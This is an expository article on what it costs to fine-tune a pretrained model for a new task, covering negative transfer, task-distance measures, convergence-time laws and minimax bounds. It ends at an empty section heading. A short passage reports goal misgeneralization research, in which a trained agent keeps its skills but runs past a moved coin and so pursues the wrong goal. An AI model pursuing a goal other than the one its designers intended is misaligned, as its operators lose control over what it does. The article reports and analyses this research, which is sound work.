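# Task similarity, transferability estimates and negative transfer: what it costs to redirect a pretrained model

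## What it costs to point a pretrained model at a new task

Developers rarely build a machine-learning system for one job from scratch. Instead, they take a neural network already trained on a large, general body of data (pretraining) and train it further on a smaller set of examples for the job (fine-tuning). The pretraining task is called the source task, and the new job is the target task. The redirection cost is the examples, training steps or computation needed to bring the pretrained model to a set performance on the target. This cost varies greatly between targets, and researchers have tried to predict it from how different the two tasks are. If it rises steeply for targets far from pretraining, it becomes harder to say how much ability a system has without specifying the task.

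Suppose the owner of a packing shed wants a camera to pick out bruised apples. The owner could start with a network that has already learned, from a million labelled photographs, to sort pictures into a thousand kinds of everyday object. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer turns the numbers from the layer below into new numbers. The numbers near the top are called features, and they respond to things like a round outline or a brown patch on red. The output layer, at the top, adds up the features with different weights to give the answer.

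The owner could train a new network of the same kind on apple photographs alone, starting from random weights. This is called training from scratch, and it is the usual baseline for judging transfer. The owner could instead freeze the pretrained network, replace its thousand-way output layer with a two-way one (bruised or sound), and train only that layer. With 2,000 features, the new layer has about 4,000 weights, while the whole network may have 25 million, so a small set of photographs may be enough. Full fine-tuning also starts from the pretrained weights and a new output layer, but it trains every layer.

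Training only the output layer works well when a weighted sum of existing features comes close to the right answer. Feature overlap is how much of the target such a sum can express. If the new task is to detect bruises and nothing in the pretrained network responds to them, no reweighting will help, and the lower layers have to change. How readily they change depends on the network's plasticity, its ability to keep learning after earlier training.

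### Optimization power needs a goal

Part of the interest in redirection cost comes from an older question about what it means to call a system powerful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, proposed a measure in two blog posts of 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank every possible outcome by some preference ordering. Take the outcome that the system brought about, count the outcomes that rank at least as high, and divide by the number of all outcomes. The smaller the share, the smaller the target that the system hit. A logarithm turns the share into bits:

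$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = \log_2 \frac{|X|}{|\{x' \in X : x' \succeq x\}|}$$

Here $X$ is the set of outcomes, $x$ is the one achieved, and $x' \succeq x$ means that $x'$ ranks at least as high as $x$. A later post, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), gives the example of a system that gets the second best of eight outcomes. It has hit a target of two in eight, which is 2 bits. Twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million. If the outcomes are not equally likely, one can replace the count with a default probability, the chance of doing at least this well if the system had not acted.

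The formula requires a preference ordering over the outcomes. If the preferences are reversed while the eight outcomes and the result stay the same, the second-best outcome becomes the seventh-best. Seven of the eight outcomes now rank at least as high, so the score falls from 2 bits to 0.19. Averaging over all possible orderings with equal weight does not solve the problem, because every outcome then scores 1.09 bits, whether it is a brilliant result or a random one.

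The score also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Splitting each of the six worse outcomes into ten changes the same achievement to two in 62, or nearly 5 bits. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, a 2019 reply to Yudkowsky, raises a version of this concern. A search that examines one small region very finely can miss far better outcomes elsewhere. A coarser search that finds them is clearly more powerful, but it is hard to see how counting states would reflect this.

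A figure that doesn't refer to a particular goal is useful mainly because the goal may be unknown or may change. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence and final goals can vary more or less independently in artificial minds, so we can infer little about what a system will pursue from how able it is. Someone worried about such a system would want to know how effectively it could pursue whatever goal it turns out to have. Yudkowsky thought the notion of a powerful optimization process was enough to discuss an AI that could do harm on a global scale, whether or not the machine was "really" intelligent.

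Yudkowsky also saw that the ordering was often missing, and suggested ways to work around it. An observer can infer preferences from behaviour and then check whether they predict what happens next, or look for good solutions to subproblems that many goals share. For example, someone who finds superconducting cables in alien machinery can tell that something optimized them without knowing what the electricity was for. Yudkowsky called intelligence "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than equating it with bits scored in one arbitrary domain. By efficiency he meant the optimization power achieved for the resources spent.

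The word "cross-domain" suggests an ability that can be directed at very different targets using similar resources, and so can be described without naming any of them. This is target-neutral capacity. An average over orderings for one fixed outcome cannot detect it. Detecting it requires giving the system new targets, measuring how well it does on each, and counting the resources used to change targets. For a pretrained model, those resources are the redirection cost.

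### Capability as quick tunability

One definition of capability already used in AI safety takes redirection into account. It grew out of work on agents that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as well as before. Their formal test for such cases is whether the agent's path looks more like the pursuit of some reward than the output of an arbitrary fixed policy, and it does not involve tuning.

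Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, added the requirement that the model be capable of the task its designers intended. They define a model as capable of a task X in a setting Y if one can quickly tune it to do X well in Y, relative to learning X from scratch. Tuning may mean fine-tuning on a little data or just writing a better prompt. They call the definition provisional and hope someone will improve on it.

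Shah and colleagues built on *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. One of its sufficient conditions for capability is that the model can be fine-tuned to do the task with much less data than pretraining used. Shah and colleagues instead compare the fine-tuning data with the data needed to train from scratch, so the two standards can disagree. Suppose a network was pretrained on ten million photographs, and a new task takes 50,000 examples to fine-tune or 60,000 to train from scratch. The network meets the Codex paper's data condition, since 50,000 is a two-hundredth of its pretraining data, but it fails Shah and colleagues' standard because pretraining gave it hardly any head start. The Codex paper adds that fine-tuning should draw out what is latent in the model and not put in something new, but the number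 of examples doesn't show which of these happened.

Neither definition sets a threshold for "quick". Both apply to one task at a time (Shah and colleagues also specify the setting), so they produce a long list of a model's capabilities but no overall measure.

### Four ways to count the cost

The effort needed to redirect a pretrained model can be measured in examples, training steps or computation, or by the error that remains after a fixed amount of any of these. A training step is one update to the weights, and a developer can run many steps on the same few examples. Computation grows with the number of steps and the size of the network, so fine-tuning a large pretrained model may need very few examples and still take more arithmetic than training a small model from scratch.

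The error left after training and the number of examples needed can rank models in opposite orders, even though both can be read from the same curve. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) plots this curve for representations, the features on which a small new predictor is trained. It shows the predictor's loss (the measure of error used in training) against the number of examples. From it, one can read the loss at a given number of examples or the number of examples needed to reach a tolerable loss.

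A toy case from Whitney and colleagues shows how the better of two representations can depend on the amount of data. Each input is a string of $d$ bits, and the label records whether the number of ones in some secret set of positions is odd or even. One representation is the raw string, and the other is the correct label, flipped at random with probability $\alpha$. Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and $\alpha$ is 10 percent. With 100 examples the noisy label is better, since repeating it is right 90 percent of the time, while the raw string is almost no help. With 2,000 examples the raw string is better, because 1,000 linearly independent examples are enough to recover the secret set exactly with simple algebra. Reaching 95 percent accuracy takes about 1,000 examples with the raw string and is impossible with the noisy label. They found that rankings also changed with the amount of data on real datasets,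 and they recommend fixing the tolerable loss in advance.

The choice of tolerance also affects the result. In *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, a survey of systems that learn from reward, Taylor and Stone (2009) reviewed five common measures: performance before any learning on the target, final performance, total reward during learning, the ratio of extra reward from transfer to reward without it, and time to reach a threshold. They judged none of them sufficient alone. The time to a threshold depends on a threshold that may be arbitrary. The ratio changes if every episode pays a fixed bonus. A learner that earns 1,000 units of reward against a baseline's 500 has a ratio of 1.0, but bonuses totaling 500 for each lower it to 0.5, though neither learner has learned anything different.

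Taylor and Stone also discuss whether to count the cost of pretraining. Someone who trains a network solely to sort apples should include it in the total. Someone who downloads a finished network can treat its training as a sunk cost, and most of the methods they reviewed were evaluated that way. Redirection cost, as defined above, excludes pretraining.

None of the five measures is suited to comparing domains, which is the most important complaint about them for any discussion of distance. A curve of cost against distance depends entirely on comparing targets, but a threshold of 95 percent may be easy to reach for apples and close to the best achievable for another target.

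### Absolute cost and saving

People often confuse how many examples a target task needs with how many pretraining saved. The packing shed might also use its photograph network, for example, to find insects inside fruit from X-ray pictures or to spot a failing conveyor motor from pictures of its sound. The figures below are invented, and each is the number of examples needed to reach an acceptable error.

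| Target | Fine-tuning | From scratch | Examples saved | Scratch ÷ fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruised apples | 200 | 20,000 | 19,800 | 100 |
| Insects in X-rays | 5,000 | 200,000 | 195,000 | 40 |
| Failing motor | 50,000 | 400,000 | 350,000 | 8 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the number of examples needed to redirect the pretrained model rises 250-fold. The number of examples saved by pretraining also rises, but the ratio of examples needed from scratch to examples needed with pretraining falls from 100 to 8, which is still a large advantage. Depending on the measure, someone could truthfully report either that redirection takes far more data or that pretraining helps more and more.

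Distance from pretraining explains only part of the 250-fold rise in the fine-tuning column, because the motor task is also harder to learn from scratch, as the from-scratch column shows. The ratio roughly corrects for this. The number of examples saved corresponds to what studies of language models call effective data transferred, which is the extra target data that a model trained from scratch would need to match the fine-tuned one. The total number of examples needed matters most to someone buying a system, while the comparison with training from scratch matters more for a claim about what pretraining put into the network. On the definition of Shah and colleagues, the network would plausibly count as capable of all three jobs.

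### When the head start is a handicap

Sometimes the saving is below zero. Negative transfer is the case where starting from a pretrained model gives a worse result on the target than training from scratch, or than some other stated baseline. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave it a formal definition. Let $A$ be a learning algorithm, $S$ the source data, $T$ the target data and $R$ the expected error on the target. Negative transfer occurs when

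$$R(A(S,T)) > R(A(\emptyset,T)),$$

that is, when the same algorithm does worse with the source data than without it. The difference between the two sides is the negative transfer gap. With a pretrained model the source data arrive only through the weights, so the natural counterpart of the right-hand side is the same network with random starting weights.

Wang and colleagues insist on comparing results from the same algorithm because a fine-tuned network may lose to the best known method for the target simply because that method suits the problem better, even if pretraining did no harm. Studies nonetheless use various baselines, so "pretraining hurt" can describe different findings. The model may have lost to the same network trained from scratch, to a smaller network built for the job, or to a model with different pretraining.

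Whether pretraining helps also depends on the amount of labelled target data. With none, the baseline is close to guessing, and almost any pretraining beats it. With plenty, the baseline is strong, and Wang and colleagues point out that even a slightly different source could then hurt performance. So pretraining on the same source task may help with 100 target examples and hurt with 100,000. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey on Negative Transfer* that nobody can compute the gap between transfer and the baseline without labelled target data. This is a problem because a shortage of labels is often the reason for trying transfer.

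### What "steep" can mean

Task distance is a number for how different two tasks are. We need this number to claim that the difficulty of adapting a pretrained model rises steeply with distance. It may depend on direction, since going from photographs to X-rays need not be as hard as going from X-rays to photographs. The first problem is how to obtain it.

If we define the distance to a target task as the number of examples that fine-tuning took, a plot of examples against distance is a straight rising line whatever the experiments find. If we define distance as the logarithm of that number, the same data give an exponential curve, so the steepness comes from the definition.

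Measures of task similarity commonly depend, at least in part, on transfer results. Taskonomy, a well-known map of vision tasks, derived its distances from the results of training one task from another. The map is useful for choosing a source task, but it can't serve as evidence that transfer between distant tasks is harder. Zhang and colleagues sort the ways of estimating similarity into three groups, based on feature statistics, test performance or fine-tuning. The test-performance group includes performance on the target, which is already part of the outcome. Transferability scores, which are meant to predict how well a pretrained model will do on a target, need the same care. They take little compute because they don't require fine-tuning, but their designers choose them because they track transfer results.

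A distance derived from transfer results can still be informative if it comes from one set of models and predicts costs for others, because those predictions could be wrong.

Feature statistics are independent of the result, but they miss some differences between tasks. A popular one, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the average features of the source inputs with those of the target inputs. It ignores what the network has to predict from those inputs. If the shed's network were given the same apple photographs and had to predict which orchard each apple came from, the distance from the bruise task would be zero, though the orchard task might be far harder to learn.

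A second difficulty is that, even with a fully independent distance, the apparent growth in the number of examples needed can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If four targets at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 need 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the number grows exponentially with distance. Relabeling the distances as 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 keeps the targets in the same order but makes the number of examples exactly proportional to distance. Neither description is more correct unless something about the distance makes the step from 1 to 2 equal to the step from 3 to 4. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raises a similar objection to measures of optimization that change when every utility is multiplied by a constant. Utilities at least have meaningful ratios between their differences, whereas many task distances may have only an order.

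One remedy is to use a distance with its own unit. Wang and colleagues, for instance, controlled the gap between source and target by altering their datasets at set perturbation rates. "Steep" then means steep per unit of perturbation rate, and the word does not carry over to gaps varied in another way.

Relabelling the axis without changing the order of the targets doesn't affect whether cost rises, or the 250-fold difference in cost between the apples and the motor. A sudden jump in cost also remains a jump if the relabelling is continuous. If fine-tuning becomes worse than training from scratch beyond some target, it still does after relabelling, though the crossing can move as far left or right along the axis as one likes.

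## Theory: distances between tasks and lower bounds on the cost of moving

Information theory gives a way to measure the distance between tasks in bits, so a difference of one bit means the same anywhere on the scale. The distance from one task to another is how much more information a network has to store to do both tasks rather than only the first. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (Achille, Paolini and colleagues, 2019) defines such a distance for neural networks. A companion paper, *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (Achille, Mbeng and Soatto, 2018), uses it to predict how long fine-tuning takes.

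### How many bits a task takes

A task here is a finite set of inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Some of the labels follow a pattern, and a model can store the pattern. The model must either memorize the other labels or get them wrong. The complexity of a dataset $D$ is the cheapest total of what the model stores and what it leaves unexplained:

$$C(D) = \min_p \Big[ L_D(p) + K(p) \Big], \qquad L_D(p) = \sum_i -\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

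Here $p$ is a model that assigns a probability to each possible label. The misfit $L_D(p)$ is the number of bits needed to write out the correct labels given the model. $K(p)$ is the model's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it.

Suppose the packing shed labels 1,000 apple photographs by tossing a coin. A model that always answers "fifty-fifty" takes a few bits to store and leaves a misfit of 1,000 bits. Memorizing the labels removes the misfit but adds 1,000 bits to the model, so the total doesn't fall. The dataset therefore counts as complex even though it contains nothing to learn. To distinguish learning patterns from memorizing, Achille and colleagues minimize $L_D(p) + \beta K(p)$, where $L_D(p)$ is the misfit, $K(p)$ is the size of the model in bits, and $\beta$ is a weight on that size. When $\beta$ is above 1, the best model of the coin tosses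 stores none of the labels, but storing a real pattern can still lower the total.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so for neural networks they replace it with the information in the weights. The trick is to store each weight only as precisely as the task requires. Take a single weight $w$, and suppose that before training its plausible values spread around zero with standard deviation $\lambda$. If moving the weight by $\delta$ raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$, storing it with an imprecision $\sigma$ raises the expected loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}h\sigma^2$. Storing it more precisely costs more information. The two costs balance at $\sigma^2 = \beta/(h + \beta/\lambda^2)$, and the total is then

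$$C_\beta = L(w) + \frac{\beta}{2}\left[\frac{w^2}{\lambda^2} + \ln\left(1 + \frac{\lambda^2 h}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The number $h$ is the curvature of the loss. A weight that can move without affecting the loss has zero curvature, so it needs no precision. If $\lambda^2/\beta$ is 1, the precision of a weight with a curvature of 1,000 takes about 5 bits. In a whole network, a matrix of curvatures replaces $h$. The result depends on the network, $\lambda$ and $\beta$, so it measures the complexity of a task as learned by a particular kind of model.

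The companion paper defines the distance from task A to task B as the extra complexity of learning both over learning A alone:

$$d(A \to B) = C_\beta(A \cup B) - C_\beta(A)$$

The 2019 paper counts only the information in the weights and leaves the misfit out of the difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that sorting everyday objects takes 100,000 bits, finding bruised apples takes 3,000, and doing both takes 100,500. The distance from objects to bruises is then 500 bits, and the distance from bruises to objects is 97,500. The joint complexity is the same in both directions, so the two distances differ by the difference in complexity between the tasks, here 97,000 bits, and the distance is always shorter from the more complex task to the simpler one.

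The distances that Achille and colleagues estimated between image datasets mostly agree with intuition. The distance from CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) to MNIST (handwritten digits) is shorter than the distance from MNIST to CIFAR-100. Inverting the colors of clothing pictures gives a task very close to the original. The definition of the distance from task A to task B requires training on A and on both tasks together, but not fine-tuning from A to B, so the distance might not predict how fine-tuning goes.

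*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) counts bits more directly, for recent language models. It measures the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task when the program can use the pretrained weights. The program might contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples, or a small set of changes to the weights. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent unaided. With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), the open model Olmo3-32B scored 72.2 percent.

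The last few points required a far longer program. Reaching 78.4 percent took about 1.2 million bits, the size of a single image file, which made the program 275 times as long as the earlier one. A smaller model, SmolLM3, kept improving until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. How far a task seems to be from pretraining therefore depends heavily on the score required.

These lengths are upper bounds, since a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. They also leave out the work of finding the program. Someone who already has the right 545 bytes can redirect the model with almost no further work, but finding those bytes takes data and training. A target can therefore be only a few bits away and still take a lot of work to reach.

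### The exponential time law

Whether training finds a nearby solution depends on the route as well as on the number of bits. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. Each step uses a small random batch of examples, so its direction is noisy. Achille, Mbeng and Soatto model the weights as a particle that drifts downhill with random kicks, and calculate the chance that it moves from a solution of the old task to a solution of the new one in a given time.

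Let $U$ be the loss on the new task plus a small penalty for large weights, and let $D$ be the strength of the noise. A path is less likely the more its velocity $\dot w$ departs from the downhill slope $-\nabla U$. Leaving aside a correction for curvature, its probability is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{4D}\int |\dot w + \nabla U|^2\, dt\right)$$

Expanding the square gives the cross term $2\,\dot w \cdot \nabla U$, which is twice the rate at which $U$ changes along the path. Its integral depends only on where the path starts and ends, so it comes outside the sum over paths:

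$$P(w_0 \to w_f) = \underbrace{e^{-[U(w_f) - U(w_0)]/2D}}_{\text{static part}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\int_{w_0}^{w_f} e^{-\frac{1}{2D}\int \left(\frac{1}{2}\dot w^2 + V\right) dt}\, dw(t)}_{\text{path part}}$$

where $V$ depends on the slope and curvature along the way. The static part compares the two end points. The path part, which they call reachability, is large only if likely routes connect them. A large drop in loss doesn't help if no likely route leads there.

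Correcting for curvature adds a term to $U$ that has the same form as the storage cost of the weights. The static part then depends on the difference in complexity, $\Delta C$. To get from probability to time, they use a 1940 formula by the physicist H. A. Kramers for how long a jostled particle takes to escape from a valley. The expected time to converge, $\tau$, is then

$$\tau \propto e^{\Delta C / D}$$

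Under this law, if one gap in complexity makes training ten times longer, a gap twice as wide makes it a hundred times longer. The noise $D$ is inversely proportional to the batch size, so doubling the batch also doubles the exponent. Even if the law is right, its steepness depends partly on training settings.

The derivation makes several simplifications. It treats the noise as white, meaning equally strong in all directions and unrelated from one step to the next, though Achille and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in real networks is neither Gaussian nor the same in every direction. It expands the loss only to second order and assumes that a single path dominates. The time formula drops the path part. Kramers's formula uses the height of the ridge between two valleys, which can be high even when both valleys are equally deep, but the paper replaces that height with the gap in complexity.

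The assumption about noise matters most for steepness. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, found that when the loss is a squared error, the noise is roughly proportional to the loss itself. The time to escape from a valley then depends on the ratio between the loss at the ridge and the loss at the bottom, raised to a power:

$$\tau \propto \left(\frac{L_{\text{ridge}}}{L_{\text{bottom}}}\right)^{k}$$

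where $k$ depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the curvature. Consider a climb from 0.01 to 0.10 and another from 1.00 to 1.09. Uniform noise makes them equally hard, because the loss rises by 0.09 in both. With $k = 5$, the power law multiplies the time by 100,000 for the climb from 0.01 and by about 1.5 for the other. Meng, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise*, also let the noise vary with the weights and proved that the escape time is polynomial in the height of the barrier, much shorter than under an exponential law. Both papers study escape from a valley on one task, not a move between tasks, but they undercut the step that produced the exponential.

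In one of two tests of their law, Achille and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image network, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) with more and more of the labels replaced at random. Complexity rises in proportion to the number of random labels, so the law predicts that training time grows exponentially with that number. The measured times followed the predicted trend, but the researchers had fitted the law's constants, including $D$, to those same measurements. One smooth rising curve is therefore weak evidence that the growth is exponential rather than following some other steep function.

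In the other test, they calculated the distances between several image datasets using ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, and measured how long it took to fine-tune from one dataset to another until the loss fell below a threshold. Fine-tuning generally took longer between more distant datasets. Moving from a complex task to a simpler related one, such as from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, was easier than moving from a simple task like MNIST to CIFAR-100.

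Some pairs never converged, so they have no convergence time to compare with the time law's prediction. The law gives a finite expected time for every gap, so an unfinished run could mean either that convergence would take very long or that no likely path exists. These pairs matter most for judging whether distant targets are out of reach, but the law is hardest to check on them.

A small distance between two tasks doesn't guarantee that moving between them is easy. Achille and colleagues point to networks trained first on slightly blurred images and then on sharp versions of them. The objects and labels are the same, so the tasks are intuitively close, yet fine-tuning failed to recover a good solution. They attribute this to the early training, which leaves the network near a poor local solution that small downhill steps don't lead out of. They conclude that the information distance gives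 only a lower bound on the difficulty of transfer, because the path training takes can make it harder.

### Measuring the length of the path

Gao and Chaudhari (2020), in *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks*, build the path into the distance. Their method gradually turns the source data into the target data while the network trains to keep up. For each picture, the network outputs a probability for every class, and these probabilities shift as the data change. The distance is the total of all the small shifts:

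$$d = \mathbb{E}_x \int_0^1 \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p_{w}(\cdot \mid x),\; p_{w+dw}(\cdot \mid x)\big]}$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The path's length depends on which source picture turns into which target picture, so the algorithm alternates between choosing the pairs that give the shortest path and training the network along that path.

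Because the distance measures changes in predictions, not weights, one can compare it between networks of different designs. Gao and Chaudhari compared a small eight-layer network with a larger one on five groups of classes from CIFAR-100, such as flowers, vehicles and carnivores. The larger network had a shorter path for every pair of groups. They suggest that it learns many features its first task doesn't need, some of which are useful for an unrelated task. The distance between two tasks therefore depends on the model that moves between them. If a larger network brings every target closer, part of its advantage is target-neutral, though five groups from one image dataset are weak evidence about very different targets.

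This distance also depends on direction. It is 0.18 from MNIST to CIFAR-10 and 0.06 in reverse, a ratio of 3. The weights' path in ordinary fine-tuning was 554.2 long for the first move and 20.6 for the second, a ratio of about 27. The paper describes the correlation with fine-tuning as strong, but it looks modest. On the five CIFAR-100 groups, the correlation statistic was 0.14, where comparing the fine-tuning distances with themselves gives 0.36. Distances based on the images alone did worse, with a statistic of 0.02 for raw pixels, and there are proofs that such distances need not predict transfer. Calculating the paper's distance also involves adapting the network to the target, so it isn't independent of transfer.

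Later work from Chaudhari's group suggests that image tasks are closer together than they look. Ramesh, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks*, found that training on one classification task brought surprising progress on seemingly dissimilar tasks, especially when the training task had diverse classes.

### How many target examples a move needs

A different branch of theory ignores the training path and asks how well any learner could do with a given amount of data. It uses a minimax bound, which takes the best possible learner and the hardest pair of tasks within a set distance. Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning with Linear and One-hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved one for three simple models. In the linear model, an input $x$ has a noisy output $Wx$, where the matrix $W$ is $W_S$ for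 the source and $W_T$ for the target. Their transfer distance is

$$\rho = \big\| \Sigma_T^{1/2} (W_S - W_T)^{\top} \big\|_F$$

where $\Sigma_T$ describes how the target inputs vary. Its square is the average extra squared error from using the source's true rule, unchanged, on the target.

Let $n_S$ and $n_T$ be the numbers of source and target examples, $\sigma^2$ the label noise, and $D$ (now a different quantity) the effective number of parameters. If the tasks are at most $\Delta$ apart, the excess error of every learner on its hardest pair is at least

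$$B = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\sigma^2 D}{256\, n_T} & \text{large } \Delta \\[2ex] \dfrac{\Delta^2}{100}\left[1 - 0.8\,\dfrac{n_T \Delta^2}{\sigma^2 D}\right] & \text{moderate } \Delta \\[2ex] \dfrac{\Delta^2}{1000} + \dfrac{6}{1000}\,\dfrac{\sigma^2 D}{r_S n_S + n_T} & \text{small } \Delta \end{cases}$$

where $r_S$ is the number of target examples that one source example is worth when the tasks are very close. Distances count as large once $\Delta$ exceeds $\sqrt{\sigma^2 D \ln 2 / n_T}$. With 1,000 parameters, unit noise and 100 target examples, that is about 2.6.

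At small distances, source examples can substitute for target examples. At moderate distances, even unlimited source data leave an error that grows with the distance. At large distances, both $n_S$ and $\Delta$ disappear from the formula. Only more target data can then lower the error, and moving the source even farther away doesn't raise the bound, because a good learner can ignore the source.

In their simulations, the error on the target also rose quadratically with distance and then leveled off. They used a validation set there to choose how much weight to give the source, with zero as an option. A test on photographs was less clear-cut. Starting from cat breeds, the measured distance was 11.62 to dog breeds, 12.35 to big cats, 13.48 to butterflies and 16.41 to planes. A network trained only on the cats did progressively worse on big cats, butterflies and planes, but its result on dogs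 did not fit the order of the distances, which they attributed to noisier labels.

The constant in the bound is very loose. Fitting a linear model to plenty of target data alone gives an excess error of roughly $\sigma^2 D / n_T$, which is 256 times the minimum that the theorem guarantees for distant tasks. A newer result closes this kind of gap for classification. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, found a rate that holds as a lower bound and that some learner also achieves, up to constant factors. With $n$ target examples and $m$ source examples, the best worst-case error behaves like

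$$\left[\, n + \frac{s^2}{1/m + \tau^2} \,\right]^{-1}$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the signal that the two tasks share, and the tilt $\tau$ measures how far the boundary between the classes turns from one task to the other. The fraction is the number of target examples that the source data are worth. If $s$ is 1 and the tilt is 0.1, then 100 source examples are worth 50 target examples and 10,000 are worth 99. At these values, no amount of source data is worth more than 100 target examples, because even enough data to determine the source task exactly can't show which way the boundary has turned in the target task.

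The formula also gives the redirection cost as a function of distance. Suppose that, ignoring constants, a learner needs the equivalent of 1,000 target examples and has unlimited source data:

| Tilt | What the source is worth | Target examples still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 625 | 375 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 975 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 996 |

The cost rises quickly at first, then flattens out just below 1,000, the cost of training from scratch. The source's worth follows a power law in the tilt, falling to a quarter when the tilt doubles. *Joint-Sparse Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Multi-Output Regression* (2026) proves a similar result for predicting many quantities at once. When the source and target differ a lot, no learner can achieve a better order of error across the whole class of problems than target data alone allows, even with every source example.

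Chen and Feng also show that the difficulty depends on how the learner may use the source. Suppose the source labels are systematically reversed, so that "bruised" tends to mean "sound". A learner that may flip the labels gets an accurate rule. Chen and Feng compared it with support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, that kept the original labels and could only reweight the examples. When the target sample is at most half the size of the source sample, the worst-case error of these classifiers is exponentially larger, whatever the weights. Flipping the labels takes very few bits to describe, so reversed tasks are close in the information distance, but they are very far apart for a learner that can't flip.

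### When the target needs something new

Other recent theorems show that a pretrained network can learn some targets from few examples even though it lacks a feature they need. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a target that is the sum of $m+1$ features of a $d$-dimensional input, where the network has already learned $m$ of them exactly in pretraining. They proved that fine-tuning can learn the missing feature from a number of examples proportional to $d$, regardless of $m$. The same number of examples isn't enough when training from a random start.

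The proof depends on a spare neuron whose weights are almost zero after pretraining. A neuron with tiny weights changes direction much faster than one with large weights, so the spare neuron turns toward the missing feature while the old ones barely move. The output layer learns far faster than the rest of the network and keeps adjusting how much the network relies on each feature. Although the pretrained features only partly overlapped with those the new task needed, the network needed extra training only to learn the missing part.

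The conditions are favorable because the target reuses every old feature, the missing one is orthogonal to all the others, and the input has many more dimensions than there are features. Declèves and Boursier (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, found a comparable saving in a simpler model when pretraining had already identified which inputs matter and the sign of each effect.

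In *Sample Complexity of Transfer Learning* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the speed of learning doesn't depend on the distance between the tasks. The paper assumes that the source's solution can be turned into the target's exactly by converting the inputs and then the outputs. With ten-dimensional inputs and the lowest whole-number smoothness for both the data and the target function, the paper's rates imply that halving the error takes 64 times as much target data with transfer and 4,096 times as much without. If the target function is much smoother than the data, learning the target directly is faster. These results depend mostly on the assumption of an exact conversion, which may not exist for unrelated tasks.

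### From lower bounds to real models

As targets get more distant, the training time predicted by the time law grows without limit, while the bounds on examples flatten out. This is because the time law describes one procedure, which starts at the old solution and has to move away from it, whereas the minimax bounds describe the best possible procedure, which can discard the old solution. A developer whose fine-tuning run stalls can restart from random weights, so the better option never needs much more time or data than training from scratch. Distance can remove the benefit of pretraining, but a steep rise beyond that point is a failure of the fine-tuning method.

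A minimax bound applies to fine-tuning within the models it covers, because it holds for any learner that has all the source data, and pretrained weights contain nothing about the source task that the data didn't. The bound means that every learner does badly on some pair of tasks at a given distance, not that every pair at that distance is hard. In the linear model, for example, a target rule that is exactly the negative of the source rule can be very far from it, but a handful of examples would reveal the reversal.

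The bounds are also hard to apply to a large network. The theorem of Mousavi Kalan and colleagues covers models with at most one hidden layer, with only one layer of weights unknown. Calculating its distance between tasks requires the true rule for the target task, which is what the developer is trying to learn. A language model's pretraining text may also contain examples of the target task, so the distance from pretraining to that task may not be a single number.

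In theory, the information distance is a lower bound on the difficulty of transfer, but a value measured on a real network isn't guaranteed to be one. The distance is the difference between two complexities, each defined as a minimum over all possible ways of storing a solution. Training finds only one of those ways, so each measured complexity is an overestimate, and the difference between them can be too high or too low.

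For large pretrained models, the firm results are upper bounds on how much information or training it takes to move to a new task. The 4,358-bit program, for example, proves that 4,358 bits are enough for one move by carrying it out. Failing to find a short program or a quick fine-tuning run doesn't prove that none exists.

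## Theory: solvable models in which pretraining turns from help to harm

The minimax bounds describe the best possible learner, but fine-tuning may keep parts of the old solution that are wrong for the new task. For a few very simple networks, researchers can calculate the errors of a pretrained model and the same model trained from scratch, and so find the point where pretraining starts to hurt. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025) worked out the clearest case in *Features are fate*.

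### A network that keeps one feature

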